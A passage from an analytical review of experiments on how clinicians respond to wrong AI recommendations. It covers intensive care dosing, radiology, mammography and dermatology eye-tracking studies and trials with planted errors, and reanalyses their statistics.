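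Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors should perhaps use some tools only when they have access to senior advice. The results support giving juniors that access, but they do not show that seniors need no advice themselves. Seniors would have let about one in six unsafe recommendations go ahead, and they rarely asked anyone else to look.

### How far the doses moved

A physician who refuses to let a machine give the recommended dose may still move their own dose towards it. Physicians changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 cases (46%).

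| Average shift after the recommendation | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (ml/h) | 80 | 40 |
| Noradrenaline (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Festor and colleagues say that unsafe recommendations probably had less influence because they were further from normal practice. The fluid results fit that explanation, but the noradrenaline results do not, because doses shifted eight times as much after an unsafe recommendation as after a safe one. For patient 3, whose safe dose was 0.04, adding 0.08 would triple the dose but leave it far below the recommended 0.54. The influence of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe cases when measured as a fraction of the distance to the recommendation.

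The safe and unsafe noradrenaline doses in the table differ by 0.36 on average. A mean shift of 0.08 could mean that every physician moved about a fifth of that distance, or that about one in five adopted the unsafe dose and the rest ignored it. It is plausible that a few adopted it outright, since physicians would have let about one in six unsafe recommendations go ahead.

For patient 2, the AI's unsafe recommendation of 0.75 shifted the physicians' doses significantly overall, but no shift was apparent among those who had not asked for senior help. The physicians most influenced by the recommendation were apparently the ones who wanted that help, which is reassuring if a senior colleague is available.

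### The nurse's challenge

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse challenged the physician's decision about whether to stop the dose. The nurse had three scripted attempts. If the physician would stop the dose, the nurse began the first attempt with, "But hasn't this AI seen thousands more patients than we have?" In the second, the nurse asked what the point of new technology was if they did not use it, and in the third, the nurse raised the legal risk of going against the AI if the patient came to harm. If the physician would have let the dose go ahead, the nurse argued for stopping it, asking, for example, whether the AI had ever seen a patient like this one.

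The physician's decision did not change in 36 of the 38 cases. The other two physicians, both junior, had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation but then agreed to accept it. Two in 38 is 5%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%.

No physician changed their mind in the safer direction. If the accepted unsafe recommendations were spread evenly between challenged and unchallenged cases, six or seven physicians heard the nurse argue against the AI and kept to the unsafe dose. This is a small result, but it bears on whether general warnings about AI help, because the nurse never mentioned the heart scan, the blood pressure or anything else that could have shown what was wrong with the dose. A real nurse who doubted a dose of 0.47 might well have mentioned the leaking valves, and the experiment didn't test how physicians would have responded to that.

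Festor and colleagues suspect that a short briefing on the technology's benefits, its limits and the legal position would have protected the two juniors, but they did not test this.

### Where physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses connected to a laptop in a backpack, so they could walk around the room. Only 19 of the 38 physicians passed the calibration and had usable gaze data.

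The loss of gaze data seems to have skewed the sample towards juniors, although Festor and colleagues saw no evidence of bias. Seniors made up 55% of all participants but only 32% of those with gaze data, which works out to gaze data for 13 of 17 juniors and 6 of 21 seniors. The gaze results therefore mostly describe juniors. The 19 physicians with gaze data had an average of 3.6 years in intensive care.

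#### The screen and its explanations

Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues counted a mean of 962 fixations in unsafe cases, 37% more than the 704 in safe ones. Fixations lasted about 0.135 seconds or longer on average, so the 258 extra ones add at least half a minute of looking.

For the explanations, the means were 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. Nagendran and colleagues call this no appreciable difference and say that the recommendation itself accounted for almost all of the increase on the screen. How well the numbers support that depends on what the two means refer to, and the wording allows two readings:

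| Reading of 94 and 75 | Extra fixations on all four explanations | Share of the screen's 258 extra fixations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for each explanation | 76 | 29% |
| Total for all four | 19 | 7% |

The phrase "almost all" fits the second reading better, but another measurement supports the first. The whole screen drew 6.5 times as much gaze as chance would predict from the area it took up in the physician's view, and the four explanations drew between 3.3 and 6.1 times as much. If the explanations together had received only a tenth of the screen's fixations, as the second reading implies, they would have filled only about a seventh of the screen. But there was one in each corner of a large television, so they probably filled a good deal more. On the first reading, nearly a third of the additional attention went to explanations.

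On either reading, fixations on explanations rose by 25%, but the sample was too small to tell whether the rise was real. If the safe and unsafe cases are treated as separate samples, the published confidence intervals imply that the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 fewer fixations to 42 more, and 42 is more than half of the safe-case mean. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the statistical power to detect a difference.

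Some shorter accounts of the experiment omit that caveat. The abstract of *Eye-tracking of clinician behaviour with explainable AI decision support* says that attention to explanations "does not differ" between safe and unsafe cases. In *Clinical Evaluation Framework Using Behavioural & Visual Attention Read-Outs for Explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) reported no significantly higher attention in unsafe cases, but then described a "lack of rescue" by explanations. The data show only that the researchers found no clear increase in attention.

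#### The chart and the monitor

Physicians did not look significantly more at the chart or the monitor after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. Festor and colleagues conclude that physicians showed no outward sign of trying to "debug" the recommendation by going back to the patient's data.

The gaze data are hard to interpret because the glasses cannot record checks made from memory. The physicians had just spent several minutes assessing the patient and choosing doses. Someone who remembers that patient 4 is on 0.34 and getting worse can see that stopping noradrenaline is dangerous without looking at the chart again.

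Blink rates suggest a different pattern of attention from fixations. Physicians blinked 12.0 times a minute when looking at the chart, monitor or mannequin and 23.7 times a minute when looking at the AI screen and its explanations. Since people tend to blink less when they concentrate, physicians may have read the AI's output less intently than the patient's data. But they always saw the AI's output last, after the hard part of the task, and they read the AI screen from across the bed but the paper chart up close. Either the order or the viewing distance might have affected blinking.

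The researchers had also hoped that gaze could identify physicians at risk of following bad recommendations. But neither fixations nor blink rate was strongly related to how much the advice influenced a physician, or to how far the physician's first dose was from the group average.

#### Rated usefulness and gaze

After the session, physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but the three similar training cases scored only 1.4. For each of the four formats, physicians' ratings did not correlate with how often they had looked at it. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that asking people whether explanations help is not enough to evaluate the explanations.

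Physicians rated the training cases lowest but looked at them most relative to their size, at 6.1 times the level expected by chance. The list of important inputs had the lowest figure, 3.3 times. They probably looked at the training cases more because these were mostly text, which takes longer to read than a chart.

The mismatch is therefore a reason to be cautious about gaze data as well as ratings, since neither measures whether an explanation changed a decision. Physicians rated the explanations highly overall, even though the explanations could not have helped them distinguish a safe dose from an unsafe one.

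### What the design could reveal

The explanations were identical in both versions of a case, so the screen for patient 2 showed the same predicted change in mortality whether it recommended noradrenaline at 0.09 or 0.75. A working system would presumably predict a different outcome for a dose eight times higher, and an implausible prediction might have alerted the physician.

The experiment also cannot show whether explanations raised or lowered the 83%, because no group saw recommendations without them. Nagendran and colleagues say a better design would have had six groups, crossing safe and unsafe recommendations with good, poor and absent explanations. Six groups would be difficult to fill, because physicians are hard to recruit.

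#### How the physicians could have noticed

Physicians had chosen their own doses before seeing the AI's, so they could notice many of the errors just by comparing the two. Their first noradrenaline doses differed from the group mean for the same patient by 0.04 on average. In five of the six patients, the unsafe noradrenaline dose differed from the safe one by at least 0.17, more than four times the usual disagreement between physicians.

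Fluid was different. The average physician was 217 ml/h away from the group mean, and for patients 2, 3 and 4 the safe and unsafe fluid doses were closer together than that. An unusual fluid dose would have been much harder to recognise as an error. (The 217 is an average over all six patients, and physicians may have agreed more closely on some of them.)

The final doses fit this. Physicians' final fluid doses were about as far from the recommendation when it was safe (171 ml/h) as when it was unsafe (155 ml/h). For noradrenaline, their final doses were 0.04 from safe recommendations and 0.30 from unsafe ones. The simplest account is that physicians saw a noradrenaline dose very different from their own, looked at it for longer and stopped it, which would have required neither the explanations nor a second look at the chart. This is an inference from averages, and a breakdown by patient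 would test it. Patient 1 would be the most informative, because both versions recommended no noradrenaline and only the fluid was wrong.

#### Why 83% may not carry over to a hospital

Several features of the experiment probably made physicians more vigilant than they would be at work. One recommendation in three was unsafe. The researchers had told the physicians that the tool was untested on current patients. After every recommendation, someone asked whether they would stop it, a question that prompts physicians to think about danger and that no one asks on a ward. They also had only one task and no time limit. The extreme doses probably made them more vigilant too.

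Other features of the simulation could have made the task harder. Intensive care physicians do not usually prescribe an exact hourly dose of noradrenaline. They set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the dose within limits. A nurse who saw the pressure rise well past the target would reduce the dose, so an overdose might not last long. In the simulation, the physicians also could not order another test or see how the patient responded to the first dose. The overall effect of the simulation's features is uncertain, but the ones that raise vigilance seem more important for a system that is usually right.

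The registered plan was to compare physicians with positive and negative attitudes to AI, which might have identified who was most at risk. The main results in the 2025 paper do not include that comparison, but they do show that seniority and previous experience with AI made no difference.

### How well physicians told unsafe from safe

The registration set out to measure physicians' "sensitivity" in detecting unsafe recommendations. In medicine, that word normally means the hit rate alone, here 83%. The signal detection measures also use the false-alarm rate, here 29%:

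d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.29) = 0.95 + 0.55 ≈ 1.5

c = −½ (0.95 − 0.55) ≈ −0.2

A d′ of 1.5 means that a physician comparing a random unsafe recommendation with a random safe one would judge the unsafe one to be worse about 86% of the time. The slightly negative c means that physicians leaned a little towards stopping.

These values are rough. Even if all 228 decisions were independent, the 95% interval for d′ would run from about 1.1 to 1.9. The calculation also pools 38 people who probably had different thresholds, which tends to make d′ too low. Physicians stopped 44 recommendations that were labelled safe. If half of those were open to reasonable objection, leaving those 22 cases out would raise d′ to about 1.9. The figure applies only to errors this extreme, and subtler errors would give a lower value.

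The abstract's 92% for unsafe recommendations, combined with the possible range of 36% to 65% for safe ones, gives a d′ between 1.0 and 1.8. Counting requests for help catches more unsafe recommendations, but this range is too wide to show whether it separates them better from safe ones.

### If unsafe recommendations were rare

In the simulation, about 59% of the recommendations that physicians stopped were unsafe (63 of 107). But a third of all the recommendations were unsafe, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a system with that rate. The table therefore applies the same stop rates, 83% for unsafe recommendations and 29% for safe ones, to 10,000 recommendations from safer systems.

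| Unsafe recommendations | Stopped in total | Stopped and unsafe | Share of stops that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 4,700 | 2,767 | 59% |
| 1 in 10 | 3,440 | 830 | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 2,954 | 83 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,905 | 8 | 0.3% |

If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, only about 3% of the stops would prevent an unsafe dose. The rest would mostly replace one acceptable plan with another. That does little harm if the physician's own dose is as good, but it loses any advantage the system had. Stopping would still be worthwhile for the patients concerned, because it would reduce the share of unsafe recommendations from 1% of all recommendations to about 0.24% of those that physicians let through.

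The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that physicians would keep stopping 29% of safe recommendations. They would probably stop fewer once they found that nearly every recommendation they stopped was acceptable. If they cut the 29% to 5% but remained equally good at telling unsafe from safe recommendations (d′ still 1.5), they would catch only about 45% of the unsafe ones. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, about 8% of their stops would be right.

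## Eye-tracking of clinicians reading images with AI

In the intensive care simulation, physicians could check a dose from memory, which eye-tracking cannot record. Radiologists' evidence is mostly in the image, often on the same screen as the AI's output, so eye-tracking can at least show whether they looked at the abnormality.

Radiology researchers used eye-tracking to study reading errors before current AI systems existed. Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *GazeRIB*, credit Kundel and colleagues with showing that fixations on chest radiographs reveal both search errors, in which the reader's eyes never land on the lung nodule, and recognition errors, in which the reader looks at it but does not recognise it as a nodule. A wrong AI output could cause a search error by drawing the eyes elsewhere, or a recognition error by making a suspicious shadow seem harmless.

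Earlier computer-aided detection (CAD) software also marked suspicious spots on images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments in which people missed more cancers when the CAD marks were inaccurate. Outside medicine, Cao and Huang (2022) tracked the gaze of non-clinicians doing a spatial puzzle with AI help. The larger the share of time people spent looking at the AI's suggestion, the more often they agreed with it.

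### A card that points to the evidence

Han and colleagues tested whether a verifiable explanation prompts readers to look at the image again. Their 56 participants were 26 medical students, 18 resident physicians and 12 attending (senior) physicians. Each participant judged whether 24 chest radiographs showed pleural effusion, with a simulated AI that gave the wrong answer on six of them. The researchers did not tell participants how often the AI was wrong. Half of the participants could open the evidence card.

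When the recommendation was wrong, participants with access to the card moved their gaze between the AI output and the radiograph 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 for those without it. They also looked at the radiograph for longer (5.12 seconds against 4.26), but the share of decision time they spent on it did not change, so they took longer over the whole decision. They switched slightly more often per second (1.09 times against 0.91), so the extra time does not fully explain the extra switching.

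In the fitted models, access to the card was associated with about a third more gaze switching when the recommendation was wrong and about a sixth more when it was right.

#### Whether participants rejected more wrong recommendations

Participants rejected 56.5% of wrong recommendations with the card and 51.2% without it, a difference of nine cases, with 168 in each group. Han and colleagues did not test this difference and do not claim that the card improved performance. A rough 95% interval for the difference, treating every case as independent, runs from 5 percentage points worse with the card to 16 points better.

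The published percentages can also be used to break down what participants did with the wrong recommendations. "Checked" refers to actions such as zooming in or opening the card, not to looking.

| Response to a wrong recommendation | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and rejected | 29 | 42 |
| Checked and followed | 19 | 21 |
| Did not check and rejected | 57 | 53 |
| Did not check and followed | 63 | 52 |
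| Total | 168 | 168 |

Participants with the card rejected 67% of the wrong recommendations they checked and 50% of those they did not. Without the card, the figures were 60% and 48%. Both groups rejected wrong recommendations more often when they checked them, but they were probably more likely to check recommendations they already doubted.

Opening the card was optional. The card group checked only 63 of its 168 wrong recommendations in any way, so it opened the card for at most 38% of them. If the card affected gaze only when someone opened it, it must have added an average of more than six switches in those cases to raise the group's average by 2.48, which would be a very large effect. The "View evidence" button may itself have reminded people to look at the image, or the groups may have differed from the start. Medical students made up 15 of the 28 people in the card group and 11 of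 the 28 in the other.

Han and colleagues cautiously report that the card group followed wrong recommendations without checking less often (31.0% against 37.5%), but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The card's association with unchecked acceptance did differ significantly between wrong and right recommendations, partly because the card group accepted right ones unchecked slightly more often, by the model's estimate.

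#### The same six images

The wrong recommendations always fell on the same six radiographs. If those were harder to read, participants would have looked at them for longer whatever the AI recommended. Differences between the images cannot explain why the card group switched more overall, because both groups saw the same images. But they could explain why the card seemed to matter most when the recommendation was wrong, since the card's cues may have been more useful on those six images. The researchers adjusted for a difficulty rating, which they describe as coarse. They could have avoided the problem by pairing each image with a right recommendation for some participants and a wrong one for others.

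The experiment also varied the stakes. Half of the participants read background text stressing that a mistake could delay treatment, and the others read that the case was routine. Which text they read had no significant effect on any gaze measure. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus reduced over-reliance, but people may take real money more seriously than background text about an imaginary patient.

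### Explanations for skin lesions

Explanations made dermatologists slightly more accurate but did not clearly make them look more carefully when the AI was wrong. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles. In the first phase, the AI gave only its diagnosis. In the second, the dermatologists saw the same images with an added explanation that highlighted a region of the lesion and named the visual feature supporting the diagnosis. Unlike the evidence card, the explanation appeared automatically with the diagnosis.

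Accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. On 16 images, that is less than half an extra correct answer per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations always came in the second phase, so seeing the images again might account for some of the gain. However, Chanda and colleagues point to evidence that physicians remember few medical images.

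Dermatologists looked more when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not it explained itself:

| Mean fixations per case | Agreed with the AI | Disagreed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 | 38% |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 | 36% |

The explanations added two or three fixations per case, which dermatologists would need just to read them. They did not increase the extra attention dermatologists gave to cases where they disagreed with the AI. Among the cases where the AI was wrong, there was no significant difference between the phases. Disagreement is also an imperfect guide to checking, since a dermatologist may look longer because the AI contradicts them, or may disagree because a long look turned up something suspicious.

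There is less work on pathologists. Chanda and colleagues describe a study by Kimeswenger and colleagues that compared where pathologists looked on tissue slides with where an AI focused, but the pathologists were not using the AI. *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy towards AI-at-the-microscope* lists potential uses of tracking pathologists, including measuring how AI changes the way they search slides.

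### How marks on an image change the search

Many AI systems for radiology mark a suspicious region without giving reasons. A mark shows the reader where to look, much as the evidence card does, but it also implies a diagnosis.

Radiologists look at a lesion for longer when software has marked it. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses on 180 chest radiographs, once with boxes around suspicious spots and once without. When a box was correct, they first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 screening mammograms with and without a commercial AI system. With AI,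 fixation time on the cancers rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds, but the radiologists did not first look at them any sooner.

The results conflict on how much of the rest of the image clinicians search when they have AI. In Gommers and colleagues' experiment, radiologists' fixations covered 11.1% of the breast without AI and 9.5% with it. In Kittisut and colleagues' recordings of eight radiologists and residents reading 80 chest radiographs, a single reader's gaze covered 20.6% of the image without AI and 10.3% with it. But Matsumoto's radiologists covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs when they had boxes.

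The order of the sessions may explain Matsumoto's result. The radiologists always read the images with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later. They may have searched more widely in the first session because the images and the task were new to them. They also took 4.9 seconds longer per image with boxes, which gave them time to cover more of the lungs. In the mammography experiment, reading time barely changed. Matsumoto's main gaze analysis also covered only the 96 images where the box was correct, so it can't show how radiologists search when the system misses something.

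The comparison in *GazeRIB* is also weak evidence, because the study was meant to use gaze to train image classifiers, not to test how AI affects readers. The narrower search in mammography is better supported.

#### Why a narrower search matters

Searching less of the breast is efficient if the AI has marked the cancer. Gommers and colleagues found that overall accuracy improved with AI. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random normal one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Radiologists detected 87.2% of cancers with AI and 81.7% without it, although that difference was not quite statistically significant.

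Searching less of the breast is dangerous when the AI overlooks a cancer, because the reader has to find it unprompted and will fixate on it less often. When the AI instead marks a harmless shadow, the mark draws the reader's eyes to it, and the reader can judge whether it looks like cancer. Lower coverage does not prove that readers missed more cancers, since peripheral vision may still pick up some lesions. The published averages also combine cancers that the AI marked with any it overlooked.

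Half of the women in the experiment had cancer. In an editorial that Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes, Jeremy Wolfe used a cancer rate of about 0.4% for real screening and called for tests at rates lower than the experiment's. Radiologists who expect cancer in half of cases may concentrate on the marks because they are so often right. In a screening clinic, where nearly every mammogram is normal, the effect on their search could be larger or smaller.

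### When the AI marks nothing

Matsumoto and colleagues deliberately included some errors that show how strongly a missing box can affect one reader. They set the boxes to mark 80% of lesions and leave 80% of normal images unmarked, and told the radiologists these rates. The table gives each radiologist's accuracy with boxes, then without them.

| Images | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
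| 96 with a lesion, correct box | 83%, 70% | 99%, 82% | 85%, 64% |
| 12 with a lesion, no box | 67%, 58% | 17%, 67% | 58%, 42% |
| 12 with a lesion, false box elsewhere | 79%, 79% | 17%, 63% | 71%, 71% |
| 48 normal, no box | 73%, 94% | 98%, 65% | 88%, 96% |
| 12 normal, false box | 92%, 100% | 17%, 58% | 83%, 100% |

With the system's boxes, reader 2 performed almost exactly like the system, detecting 80.8% of lesions and correctly calling 81.7% of normal images normal. Twelve lesions were in images where the system drew no boxes. Reader 2 found eight of these without the system and two with it. The other two readers did slightly better on these lesions with the system than without it.

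Matsumoto and colleagues report an "adoption rate" of 94.6% for reader 2. This rate counts both accepting a box and agreeing that an unmarked image was normal, so it isn't the share of boxes that reader 2 accepted. It seems to leave out the 12 images that combined an unmarked lesion with a false box, since the published figures add up only without them. Responses to the false boxes on normal images are more informative. Reader 2 accepted eight of these 12 boxes, and the other readers accepted one each.

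Reader 2's results on the unmarked images look more like a change of threshold than a loss of skill. With the system, reader 2 found two of 12 lesions and raised one false alarm on 48 normal images. Without it, reader 2 found eight of the same lesions but raised 17 false alarms. If H is the share of lesions found and F the share of normal images called abnormal, then:

with the system: d′ = z(0.17) − z(0.02) ≈ 1.1, c ≈ 1.5

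without it: d′ = z(0.67) − z(0.35) ≈ 0.8, c ≈ 0

Twelve lesions are too few to distinguish the two values of d′, but the criterion shifted considerably. Reader 2 apparently took the absence of a box as strong evidence that the lungs were clear. Practice between sessions is an unlikely explanation because it should not have caused 16 more false alarms.

Reader 2 was also the quickest. On the correctly boxed images, reader 2 typically spent 5.2 seconds and covered 53% of the lungs, while the others spent 13 to 15 seconds and covered 74% to 86%. But reader 2 was quick without boxes too, and three readers are too few to tell whether fast readers generally depend more on the system.

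#### Missed cancers in mammography

A larger experiment found a similar effect among specialists using a commercial AI system. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system had missed and 14 normal cases that it had wrongly marked.

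For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their fixation rate fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers, who suggest that readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area, and so missed lesions.

Fixations fell by about 6% while the detection rate fell by nearly half, so the reduction in fixations seems too small to explain most of the missed cancers. The overall fixation rate also does not measure whether readers looked at the cancers themselves. Readers may have looked at them as often as before and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them, as reader 2 seems to have done with the unmarked nodules. Measuring dwell time on each missed cancer, with and without AI, could show whether readers overlooked the cancers or dismissed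 them. If they looked at the cancers for as long as before, warning them to search more widely would probably do little good.

By contrast, the readers did better with AI on normal cases that it had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did so with it. The AI had marked three places on the mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. These low scores may have reassured the readers, even though the researchers counted the marks as false alarms.

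In both sets of errors, readers judged fewer cases suspicious when they had AI. A higher threshold for suspicion would produce this pattern, hurting readers on missed cancers but helping them on false alarms. The AI session always came second, so some of the shift might have happened without AI.

These losses do not show that AI would cause more missed cancers overall. Suppose that 40 of 10,000 women have cancer and the AI misses four of them. If readers would find 71% of those four alone but only 39% with AI, they would miss about 1.3 more cancers with AI. They would make up for this if the AI helped them find about 1.3 more of the other 36, or about 4%. Taib and colleagues chose their cases to study errors, so their mix of cases cannot show whether the gains would outweigh the losses.

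### Why readers returned to the image but physicians did not return to the chart

When the recommendation was wrong, Han's participants looked back and forth between it and the radiograph more often, especially if they had the card. Physicians in intensive care did not look significantly more at the chart or monitor after an unsafe recommendation. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the different results.

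The obvious difference is the content of the explanations, as the card directed people to a place in the image and the bedside explanations described the model's calculation. Unless the six images were unusual, this cannot explain most of the contrast with the bedside, because Han's participants without a card also switched about 50% more often when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. That increase was larger than the one associated with the card. Han and colleagues also compared the card against no explanation rather than against a list of important inputs, so they did not test whether pointing to evidence works better than describing the model.

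The task probably matters more. A reader has to inspect a radiograph to decide whether it shows fluid, and the relevant part is usually visible in one place. Choosing a dose requires knowing several facts and how they interact. For the patient with leaking heart valves, a card pointing to the ultrasound result would have helped only a physician who knew why that result made noradrenaline dangerous. Han and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to tasks with several sources of evidence or with non-visual data.

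The physicians could also compare the recommendation with a dose they had already chosen. Han's participants had not recorded a diagnosis first, so some of their looking at the radiograph was part of making the diagnosis rather than checking the AI. Nobody has separated these two activities in the gaze data. Asking participants for a diagnosis before showing them the recommendation would separate the two, and might greatly reduce the number of switches.

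Distance to the evidence is a weaker explanation. Han's participants had the AI output and the radiograph on a single screen and switched between them about once a second, which would be impractical with a television across the bed and a paper chart. The effort-and-benefit account predicts more checking when checking is easier. However, the bedside physicians had no time limit, so they could easily have looked at the monitor for a few seconds.

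The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. The bedside gaze data covered 38 unsafe recommendations, while Han's participants saw 336 wrong ones. The card was associated with a 20% rise in dwell time on the image, and the bedside experiment could easily have missed a similar rise in time spent on the chart.

On current evidence, the task and having already chosen a dose seem more likely than the explanations to account for most of the difference. A bedside experiment could test this by giving some physicians a card that says "Check the heart scan in the handover note" and others the list of important inputs. Half of each group would choose a dose beforehand. If the card helped only physicians who had not yet chosen a dose, it would mainly be affecting how they first assess the patient rather than how they check the AI.

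## Experiments with planted errors: how often clinicians follow wrong advice

Other experiments have planted errors and counted how often clinicians follow them, without tracking eye movements. Clinicians usually do much worse with a wrong recommendation than with a right one. It is harder to say how much of this gap the wrong recommendation caused, because the best-known experiments did not measure how clinicians did without advice.

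### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. For each mammogram, the screen showed a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks, and the radiologist then chose a category. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

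| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the field, according to the Radiological Society of North America's news report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

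The table also shows that inexperienced radiologists departed from right suggestions about 20% of the time (100 − 79.7). They departed from wrong suggestions at least 20% of the time, and perhaps more often, because some may have rejected the suggested category but chosen another incorrect one. If every incorrect rating repeated the AI's category, d′, which measures how well people tell wrong recommendations from right ones, was about 0 for the inexperienced group, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. It was about 1.5 for the intensive care physicians, but the errors they were shown were much more extreme.

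Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly without one. If correct suggestions helped inexperienced radiologists reach 79.7% accuracy, wrong ones lowered their accuracy by less than the full 60 points compared with working alone.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the readings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same incorrect advice either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, in which case teaching clinicians how AI fails would address only part of the problem.

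### Harm from wrong advice and loss of right advice

The lack of a baseline also makes it harder to interpret a randomised trial of physicians using a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports that 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional. For one group of 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Roughly 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

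Physicians in that group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. They ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

But the other group had ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations for all six cases. The gap therefore reflects both the wrong recommendations, which misled some physicians, and the lack of correct ones that may have helped the other group.

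As a rough calculation, suppose the averages cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three without planted errors. The group with planted errors then put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the altered cases (90.5 − 2 × 14.4), 29 points below the other group. If physicians working alone would have managed 80% on these cases, wrong recommendations account for 18 points of that gap and the lack of right ones for 11. If they would have managed only 70%, the split is 8 and 21.

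There is some reason to think that most of the gap was harm from the wrong advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Right advice evidently did not help those physicians much. However, the physicians in Pakistan worked on different cases and may have used ChatGPT better after 20 hours of training.

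The trial does not show that such training is useless, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have done worse still. (A follow-up trial added a nudge meant to prompt checking.)

An experiment with an unaided baseline gives clearer evidence of harm. Kücking and colleagues (2024) gave 223 health professionals a simulated diagnostic task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the professionals' unaided level, and that correct ones made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That presumably means ten times the odds, since a probability of 50% cannot rise tenfold. Ten times the odds would raise it to 91%.

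#### Making the same mistake without the AI

A clinician may give the same wrong answer as an AI without having followed it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the consultations, a commercial AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it generated diagnoses that the doctor could not see. The researchers planted no errors, but the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in more than a third of consultations.

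| Doctor's first diagnosis | Assistant hidden | Assistant visible |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right: doctor agreed | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Assistant wrong: doctor agreed | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Assistant wrong: doctor correct | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

Doctors who could see the assistant made the mistake 57% of the time, compared with 40% for those who could not, so seeing it accounts for only about 17 points. Even that difference is uncertain, because the 95% interval after adjustment ran from 3 points fewer to 37 points more.

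The doctors' agreement with the assistant's diagnosis rose by 18 points when the diagnosis was right and by almost the same amount when it was wrong, so they seem to have had little idea when to follow it.

The last row of the table is not in the paper. It comes from subtracting the correct diagnoses that matched the assistant's from all correct first diagnoses, and it assumes that two correct diagnoses always count as a match. If that assumption holds, doctors were less than half as likely to reach the correct diagnosis when they could see the assistant's wrong one. The row includes only 20 correct diagnoses, so this result is only a reason to look again in a larger study.

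The assistant still seems to have helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 65% without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Who catches the errors

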